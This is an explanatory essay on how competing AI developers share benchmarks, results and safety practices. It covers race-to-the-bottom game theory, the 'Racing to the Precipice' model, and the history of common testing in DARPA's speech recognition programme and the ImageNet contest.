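# Competition and cooperation among AI developers: shared benchmarks, shared safety practices and the incentive to improve

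## What AI developers can share, and why competition complicates it

AI developers compete for customers, staff and capital, but they also run their systems on the same tests, build on each other's published research and sometimes warn each other of dangers. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whatever a frontier lab shares may help the whole field improve, but it may also help a rival overtake that lab.

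Developers do much of their sharing through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of a thousand mathematics problems, with the score being the percentage a system gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark. Developers who see the questions beforehand can prepare the answers, so careful organisers withhold some questions, known as a held-out test set. Once the best systems all score close to full marks, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation.

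### Five things rivals can share

A lab can share a test, its results, its methods, a warning of a threat, or a promise of restraint, and it gives up something different in each case.

A lab that shares a test lets rivals use, for free, questions it paid experts to write and check. A bigger drawback is that the lab loses control over how models are compared. Once everyone runs the test, the lab's own models are ranked alongside its rivals', perhaps not at the top. If the lab publishes the questions along with the scoring rule, they may also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test unreliable.

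A lab that publishes its results gives up some control over what others believe about it. A poor score can lose it customers, while a very good one shows rivals what is possible and how far they have to go.

Sharing methods helps rivals most directly, because a rival that reads how a lab did something can skip the failed attempts. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from work that somebody else paid for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists it among the advantages of entering a market late, alongside better knowledge of customers and regulations. Keeping papers secret only partly prevents free-riding, since a rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a lab's product, a technique called distillation.

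Free-riding weakens the incentive to do research, because whoever pays for a discovery keeps only part of its value. In a model from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), it also leads some firms to delay entering the market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few enter. But a lab has less reason to hurry if following is nearly as profitable as leading, so Askell and colleagues expect less corner-cutting where the advantage of being first is small. Labs can also use their methods to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader in a technology shares other discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology.

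A lab's warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal its progress to competitors, because a lab usually finds such a capability by building a model that has it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has proof of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it. If it does, defenders fix the problem, but a rival that believes the warning also guesses at the progress behind it and may make its next investment sooner. In this model, the labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

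A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 60% of the labs holding such proof are advanced, and that a warning is worth 1.4 to the lab before its own reporting costs. If a rival speeds up, that lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 2 and a less advanced lab's by 1. The rival finds speeding up worthwhile only if it thinks the sender is at least 40% likely to be advanced. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival then speeds up after half of all warnings, and an advanced lab warns less than half as often as a less advanced one. This result is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

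A promise of restraint is a commitment not to build or release something until certain conditions hold. Labs make such promises in their published safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. A lab that keeps its promise loses time and, if its rivals do not show the same restraint, its competitive position. These promises are also hard to check, because outsiders can rerun a test on a released model but cannot easily see an unannounced training run.

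### When the score becomes the target

Shared tests have another drawback, which affects everyone who relies on the scores. A measure works less well once people make it a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when the authorities used them for control.

Benchmarks have the same problem. A score is a fair guide to ability as long as labs aren't trying to raise the score itself, but they have a reason to do so once customers and investors read the leaderboard. A lab can train on leaked questions or on thousands of new ones in the same style, or it can submit many versions of a model and publish the best score. If chance alone shifts a score by about 2 points up or down, a lab that submits ten equally good versions can expect the best to score about 3 points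 above their true level. These tactics are forms of overfitting, which means improving on a particular test without improving at the ability it is meant to measure. A held-out test set prevents training on leaked questions but does much less against the other tactics.

A common test can speed up a whole field if its tasks are close to what users need, because labs then have to improve their products to raise their scores.

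### The race to the bottom in numbers

Suppose two labs are developing similar systems, and each can either work carefully, which takes longer, or cut corners. The numbers in the table below are invented. The first in each pair is lab A's gain and the second is lab B's.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

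If lab B is careful, lab A gains 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A arrives late and gains 0 by being careful, but gains 1 by cutting corners too. A therefore gains more by cutting corners whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both labs cut corners and gain 1, when they could have gained 3 by both being careful. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because it expects to lose ground to rivals that do. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the name to the frontier labs in July 2026, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on slowing development that cited "intense competitive pressure".

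The incentives change if a lab that cuts corners while its rival is careful loses customers, staff or government contracts over it, and so gains 2 instead of 4. A now does better to be careful if B is careful, by 3 to 2, but still does better to cut corners if B does, by 1 to 0. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both cut corners, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A gains an average of 3p by being careful and 1 + p by cutting corners, so being careful is better when p is above one half.

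That makes possible a race to the top, in which competitors raise their safety standards because customers, staff, governments or rivals reward them for it. But such a race is guaranteed only if the reward reaches the careful lab. If the customers who leave the careless lab move to the careful one, so that the careful lab gains 2 instead of 0, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

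There is disagreement about which of these games the real labs are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, argue that it depends on how large the risk of a disaster is compared with the profit from going further. When the risk is relatively small, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, as in the original table. When it is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. They point to the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a chief executive risks very little by making them.

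### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

A table of two labs and two choices leaves out differences in skill, additional competitors, and uncertainty about who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all three in a short model that later work still uses as its starting point.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

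A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so skill mostly decides the race when the maximum skill, µ, is large, while recklessness mostly decides it when µ is small.

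Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. In the first case, neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each expects to win half the time. A team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it now runs a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of half a percentage point offsetting the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so both stay fully safe.

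In the next case, each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so stronger teams take fewer risks. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

In the final case, both capabilities are public. The leader sets its safety level equal to the gap between itself and the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the runner-up could then draw level only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader stays in front, with an 80% risk of disaster. In three out of four races the gap is smaller than 1, and the average risk across all races is 5/12, or about 42%.

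The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for this race and some variations on it:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

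Reducing enmity between teams makes a race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a less capable team is then less likely to win by taking more risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

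Surprisingly, information about capability can make a race more dangerous. A public leaderboard brings a race closer to the right-hand column, and when the top systems sit a point or two apart, it shows each lab that a small sacrifice of safety might decide the outcome. In the bottom row, however, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a weak team that can see it is well behind has no reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for races with low enmity and a low µ. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but labs that test their models every week cannot return to it.

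### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about states racing for a military technology, but their equations include the 2013 model as a special case. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably a lead turns into victory:

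chance that side 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here k is a side's capability minus its safety level. If side 1 leads by 0.1 in k, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer depends on how much luck affects who wins. When capabilities are public, rivals who find themselves far apart compete less, but rivals who find themselves close together cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. Public information was safer until m reached about 6, and private information was safer beyond that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so close rivals who can see each other's capabilities soon stop doing it.

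Two cases from 1957 illustrate both effects. That October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not verify this, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Sputnik's launch the same month, which anyone could observe, showed that the space race was close, and an American satellite followed within four months. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and nobody has a way to measure decisiveness.

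The danger of a public ranking in AI depends on how much a small lead is worth. Several labs can sell similar models at the same time, and in that kind of market a lab can survive being slightly behind. The ranking becomes more dangerous if labs come to believe that the first to pass some threshold will take everything.

Both models also have each side choose its level of safety once, so neither can respond to the other's restraint with its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their development speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the risk of disaster grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable outcomes, but restraint is harder to sustain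 the longer a firm's progress can stay hidden. Suppose safety research advances at half of full development speed, one firm keeps to that pace, and the other races undetected for six months. The racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and a late response does not remove that lead.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. The older models examine what happens when rivals know each other's strength, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when rivals can see each other's conduct in time to respond. A leaderboard of released AI models reveals a good deal about rivals' strength but gives little timely information about their conduct. Detecting a rival's conduct quickly doesn't always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt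 each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced the player by one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, players took as many unsafe moves under the 90% ceiling as under the 60% one, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest analysis, of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead also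 tended to play more safely, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. These patterns need to be replicated, since the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed. The experiment also never varied what players knew about each other, so it cannot settle the argument over information.

### Conditions for cooperation

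Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, asked what would make labs more likely to choose care. They named five conditions, each of which corresponds to something in the original payoff table:

- High trust: each lab thinks it likelier that the other will be careful. This is p.
- Shared upside: the gain when both are careful, 3 in the table, goes up.
- Low exposure: a lab that is careful alone loses less, so the 0 goes up.
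- Low advantage: a lab that exploits a careful rival gains less, so the 4 goes down.
- Shared downside: the result when both cut corners, 1 in the table, looks worse.

With the original numbers, trust alone gives a lab no reason to be careful, because cutting corners earns more at every value of p. Once the payoff of 4 falls to 2, the better choice depends on how much the lab trusts its rival. Trust can also build on itself, because a lab that visibly relies on a rival gives the rival a reason to rely on it. It can break down in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder by raising the reward for exploiting a careful rival.

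The paper recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about how far the labs' interests conflict, joint research (including agreement on particular benchmarks), more openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards for high standards. Labs can do all this and keep to a common level of safety while still competing on price, speed and quality, much as drug companies do. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive.

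Askell and colleagues acknowledge that treating labs as either careful or careless is a simplification. A lab may cut safety work too far without realising it, and rivals may disagree about whether it has broken an agreement. Experience in other industries suggests that somebody outside the group has to be able to punish violations. American chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally rate the nuclear institute as more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

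## The DARPA speech recognition programme: rivals tested on the same data

In the mid-1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, began paying rival companies and universities to build speech recognition systems, which it tested on the same recordings. The teams competed for DARPA's money but met twice a year to compare results and explain their methods. DARPA could enforce the rules because it could stop funding a team that ignored them. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), that authority and its budget let DARPA make common testing the norm in AI research.

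### How the field lost its credibility

Early researchers in language technology promised more than they could deliver. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that this was unlikely to change soon. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, chaired the committee. American agencies lost interest in the subject, and in 1968 the field's professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name (Church and Liberman, 2021, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*).

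Pierce then attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that researchers were winning funding through glamour and deceit, and that their projects produced little reliable knowledge.

DARPA set numerical targets for speech recognition in 1971. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, describe a five-year programme whose systems had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken by many people, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in 1976. But the teams had built systems for different subjects, including travel budgets and document searches, so nobody could compare their scores directly. DARPA did not start a similar programme until the mid-1980s.

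Kenneth Church, a language researcher who worked through this period, credits the revival to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Wayne answered Pierce by measuring every team's progress in the same way, so that sponsors no longer had to rely on impressive demonstrations. In *Emerging trends* (2017), Church argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

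Common testing began before Wayne ran the programme, which suggests that he was not the only person responsible for it. AI Magazine (2020) gives his years as a DARPA programme manager as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. BBN, a research company and contractor, had started work in April 1985, according to the final report by Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*. The proceedings of a March 1987 workshop, DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), list a Commander Sears as the programme's manager. Wayne may still have influenced the programme from elsewhere in government.

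### One round of testing in 1987

The first round of common tests ended at that March 1987 workshop. The tests used Resource Management, a set of recordings of people reading out the kind of questions and commands a naval officer might give to a database of ships. Pallett (1987) set out the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* on behalf of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement institute, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

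BBN wrote 2,200 sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The bureau gave much of this material as training data to the two teams taking the test, BBN and Carnegie Mellon, and kept other recordings back.

In the last week of February, the bureau sent out the test recordings. One set, for systems meant to work for any speaker, had ten sentences from each of ten speakers. Another, for systems trained on one person's voice, had 25 sentences from each of four speakers. A team had to report results for all 100 sentences in its set, so it could not leave out any its system handled badly. It also had to run them twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow each other and once without. The rules barred teams from tuning their systems on the test recordings.

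Three people also visited both labs and read 30 sentences each, to test the systems under conditions closer to a live demonstration. The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the labs processed the rest later.

Computers scored the tests, following shared conventions about what counted as a word, which treated "Hong Kong" as one word, for example, and "Bering Strait" as two. Each lab could use its own scoring software in this round, and the bureau collected the results for closer analysis. NIST's role later grew. Under the arrangement described in Pallett's *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*, it coordinated the shared data, designed the tests and analysed the results.

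The round ended with three days of meetings in San Diego. Nine organisations reported on their research, including Texas Instruments, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the speech recognition company Dragon Systems. BBN and Carnegie Mellon had to document their grammars and system designs as well as their scores, so everyone could see which approach had done better and read how it worked.

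The test had weaknesses that later benchmarks share. The recordings were new to the teams, but both labs already had the full list of 2,200 sentences. Pallett acknowledged that some grammars had been fitted to that list, test sentences included. He also let teams rerun the test to compare techniques, but warned that heavy reuse amounted to training on the test.

### Measuring mistakes with word error rate

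The programme's main measure became the word error rate. Scoring software lines up a system's output with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the system gives the wrong word, deletions (D), where it misses a word, and insertions (I), where it adds one. If the correct transcript has N words, then:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "how many ships were in the gulf on the third" and the system produces "how many chips were in gulf on the third day". It has substituted "chips" for "ships", deleted "the" before "gulf" and inserted "day". Three errors in the ten words spoken give a word error rate of 30%.

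In March 1987, teams had to report the percentage of spoken words their systems recognised, but reporting insertions (extra words the system added) was optional at the word level. The system in the example would score 80%, because it recognised eight of the ten words and its extra word would not count against it. A system could improve this score by guessing more words, whereas the word error rate penalises bad guesses.

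Teams also reported the percentage of sentences with no mistakes, a much harder standard. The test sentences for unfamiliar speakers averaged 8.4 words. If mistakes fell at random, a system that got 94% of words right would get only about 60% of these sentences entirely right.

The set of 100 sentences was also too small to separate close rivals. It contained 836 words, so chance alone would typically move an error rate of 6% by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction, and by more if mistakes came in clusters, as they do when a system struggles with one person's accent. Church and Hestness (2019) complain in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that leaderboards still rarely show this uncertainty.

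### Error rates on harder and harder tasks

DARPA replaced its tasks with harder ones as systems improved. After five years, it moved from Resource Management to recordings with an unlimited vocabulary and some spontaneous speech (Doddington, *CSR Corpus Development*). The table gives approximate results for leading systems.

| Task | Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read sentences, 1,000-word vocabulary | 6% in 1988 with a grammar, nearly 30% without |
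| Wall Street Journal | Read newspaper text | 7% in the mid-1990s |
| Switchboard and similar tests | Telephone conversations between strangers | 43% in the mid-1990s, 25–30% around 2002, 6% in 2016 |

Because the tasks changed, progress can be measured only within a row. The 2002 figure comes from Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, which also describes a new DARPA programme. The programme aimed to cut errors on telephone conversations to a fifth of their existing level within five years, which would have meant an error rate of 5–6%. Microsoft reported 5.9% on Switchboard in 2016, about nine years after the target date.

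Microsoft's result was close to the rate at which human transcribers disagree with each other. Church and Hestness warn against concluding that the machines were as good as people, because two people may reasonably disagree about a mumbled word, while a machine makes mistakes that no person would. They also report that Jack Godfrey, who worked on Switchboard, saw systems do much worse on sponsors' real tasks than on the standard tests.

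The choice of speakers may have been one reason for such gaps. Seven of the ten speakers in the 1987 test for unfamiliar voices were men. A related DARPA collection, TIMIT, had 630 speakers, of whom 70% were men and 92% were white, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning. A low average error rate on such recordings is weak evidence that a system works well for everyone else.

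### Why teams kept trying

Rivals could free-ride on the methods a team explained to them, but DARPA's programme reduced this problem, mainly through its funding. DARPA paid for the research, so a team whose idea spread had not paid the whole cost of finding it. The scores also affected future funding. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recalled that metrics became a key condition of DARPA grants. One described the attitude under Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, as "show me the metrics".

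Reputation mattered too, since teams presented their results in front of their main competitors and the officials who funded them. Each round used new test recordings, so a team could not keep its position by preparing answers to the last test. A team could catch up by copying the best published method, but it needed an idea of its own to get ahead. The inventor of a method had a head start until the next workshop. No one ran a version of the programme in which methods stayed secret, so we cannot know how much disclosure reduced the teams' effort.

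Common scoring also changed how researchers worked between rounds. Church recalls that people who had objected to testing twice a year began testing their own systems every hour. They could make a small change, see whether the error rate fell, and keep the change if it did.

Carnegie Mellon's work shows how quickly a better method could take over. At the 1987 workshop, one of its groups presented a component that relied on more than 150 pronunciation rules, while BBN was using hidden Markov models, which learn speech patterns statistically from recordings. A year later, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, Kai-Fu Lee, had built Sphinx, a system based on hidden Markov models that produced the 1988 results in the table. James Baker had already used the method at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, before co-founding Dragon Systems, but the common task let its supporters show that it worked.

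This openness ended once speech recognition became a large business. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft built their systems on private data, and by the early 2020s, according to *Datasets*, no major open benchmark was sufficient to train a competitive system.

### The common task according to Liberman and Donoho

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who took part in DARPA's language programmes from the mid-1980s, calls this way of working the common task method. He and Wayne credit DARPA's breakthroughs to clear numerical goals, strong funding over several years and the common task itself, according to AI Magazine's summary of their article. On this view, even small improvements add up, because each team can measure them reliably and build on other teams' work.

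The statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues list his three elements in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*: a public set of training data, competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores their entries. The 1987 round had the first two but only part of the third, since the labs scored themselves. Narayanan (2024) notes in *Pre-read*, a guide for students, that Donoho thinks the framework is the machine learning idea most neglected in statisticians' training.

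Liberman and Wayne helped to build the programme they praise, and they acknowledge that growing datasets and faster computers contributed to its success. Because these arrived alongside common testing, the effect of the testing is hard to isolate. The best comparison is the 1971 programme, which had numerical targets and several years of funding but no common task. It produced influential systems, but sponsors had no clear way to compare them. This supports the claim that common tests restored confidence and helped good methods spread, but it does not show how much slower progress would have been without them.

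### Did common scoring narrow research?

Church helped bring statistical methods back into language research and later worried that they had succeeded too well. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Church recalls that he and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table". Few papers in the field included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church and Hestness argue that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard", in which a paper needed good numbers but no longer had to explain why a method worked.

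A related objection is that benchmarks discourage researchers from trying new ideas, which usually score badly at first. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, whose work *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews, argue that when publication depends on record scores, it is safest for researchers to make small improvements to proven methods. They point out that several rival approaches faded rapidly after deep learning, which uses large neural networks, took off around 2014. They partly blame benchmarks, which favoured deep learning because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. But deep learning may also have displaced the other approaches because it was better at the tasks.

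Church and Liberman reply that neural networks were out of fashion for years, and that some researchers believe the field was slow to accept them because it had no good way to check whether they worked. Shared benchmarks later helped show that they did, most famously in the ImageNet contest for image recognition. Church and Hestness add that reviewers tended to favour papers from their own school of thought before common testing. They still think the field is better off with evaluation than without it.

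Both sides can be right, because the effect of a common test depends on how developed a new method is. The test helps an unpopular method that already works, since sceptics can see its score. It does little for a method that needs ten more years of research, and can hurt it if funders look only at the latest results. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks through the years when others had lost interest. Funders can make it easier to persist by setting aside money for ideas that are not yet competitive. DARPA did this in a programme launched around 2002, which funded radically different approaches to speech recognition as well as work to lower error rates.

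## ImageNet: a public contest that spread a method

DARPA could set rules for its speech teams because it paid them. University researchers had no such power over entrants to the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an image recognition contest they organised every year from 2010 to 2017. Almost anyone could enter, and one 2013 team included a high-school student. The contest still helped to change the methods of a whole field within about a year.

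### The photographs and the hidden labels

ImageNet began as a dataset. In 2006, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to collect images for every noun in English (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Li's team searched the internet for candidate photographs and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each one showed. About 49,000 people in 167 countries did this work, according to *Datasets*. By August 2014, the collection held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

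The contest used 1,000 of those categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who helped organise it, describe its setup in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). From 2012, entrants received about 1.3 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for checking their progress, and were tested on another 100,000. PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest that inspired this one, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. Some ImageNet categories were also very similar, including about 120 breeds of dog.

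Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things. A system that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry beside an apple could be right and still lose the point, so the organisers allowed five guesses per photograph. The contest's main measure, the top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong:

top-5 error = test photographs with no correct guess / all test photographs

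A system guessing at random would have an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and giving smaller penalties for near misses such as the wrong breed of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers kept the simplest.

Teams had about four months to prepare. They received the test photographs without the labels and uploaded their guesses for the organisers to score. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that publishing the labels would have made overfitting too easy, and that the number of images made it impractical for the organisers to run every team's software. The organisers announced the results at the end and invited successful teams to explain their methods at a workshop. A server then scored further attempts throughout the year, up to two a week per team.

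### Winning error rates from 2010 to 2017

The table combines results from Russakovsky and colleagues, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and the organisers' slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*. The number of entries covers all the contest's tasks, which came to include locating objects as well as naming them.

| Year | Winner in image classification | Top-5 error | Entries |
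|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs with two American universities | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | Momenta and the University of Oxford (SENet) | 2.3% | 115 |

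Reports on the contest often compare these figures with a human error rate of 5.1%. That number comes from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12% wrong. Many of the first person's mistakes involved telling similar animals apart, so they are weak evidence about everyday vision. Systems did worse than people on small objects, filtered photographs and drawings.

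By 2017 the benchmark was close to saturation, and the organisers retired the classification contest. Russakovsky and colleagues had found that about 0.3% of the test labels were wrong.

### AlexNet's margin in 2012

The early winners designed by hand the features that software should extract from an image, such as patterns of edges, and then trained a fairly simple program to sort images by those features. The winning error rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011.

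Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton instead used a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels. The network slides small filters across the image, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes their network, which had 60 million adjustable parameters. Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house on two graphics cards, which suit neural networks because they can do many simple calculations at once.

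The network, later named AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up from the University of Tokyo, so it made 37% fewer mistakes. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within one percentage point of each other. With 100,000 test photographs, chance was very unlikely to move AlexNet's score by more than 0.4 percentage points, so luck could not explain its lead.

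*Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for methods that researchers developed for their own reasons. Convolutional networks already dated from the 1980s, and one called DanNet had won four smaller image contests in 2011 without changing the field. ImageNet's task was large enough to show the method's advantage. *Datasets* notes that a rival method had done about as well as neural networks on the small handwriting tests of the 1990s, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. A common test that is too small or too easy can therefore hold back a good method.

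### How rivals caught up within a year

Krizhevsky presented the paper in Florence in October 2012. Hsu reports that some veteran researchers remained unconvinced. Most entries in the 2013 contest nevertheless used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's 2012 score. A group at Oxford had an error rate of 27.0% with older methods in 2012. Its error rate fell to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when its own deep network came second.

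Rivals could work this quickly because the paper described the network's design and the training images were available to everyone. A team could rebuild the network and check its work against the published error rate. Krizhevsky's web page also offered code for running convolutional networks on graphics cards, and other researchers soon released free tools. Oxford's 2014 entry used one of these, Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley.

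The exact AlexNet code stayed private until March 2025, when the Computer History Museum released it after five years of negotiation. Google had acquired the code when it bought DNNresearch, the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had formed. Many of the versions that circulated before the release were reconstructed from the paper. Rivals needed only a good description and a public test to copy this method.

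The inventors were rewarded despite copying on this scale. The Toronto team held first place for only one contest, but Krizhevsky was working at Google by March 2013, months before the next results came out and rivals overtook the team. Participation also grew. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. These numbers don't measure how hard each team worked, but they give no sign that openness discouraged people from competing.

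### What companies published and what they kept

Companies had good reasons to publish. A win was a credible advertisement because a university group had scored the entries. The New York Times covered the 2015 contest on the day the results came out, according to ImageNet (2015). Publishing also helps a company hire researchers, who want credit for their work and can cite a published result when they change jobs. Google's purchase of DNNresearch shows how much a company might pay for people with a strong result.

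A winning paper gave away less than it seemed to, because a rival could copy the network's design but not the private photographs a company might train it on or the products that would bring in customers. Privacy is another reason to keep such data secret. *Datasets* points out that companies can instead share a trained model, which passes on some of what it learned from the data, although people can sometimes reconstruct personal data from the model.

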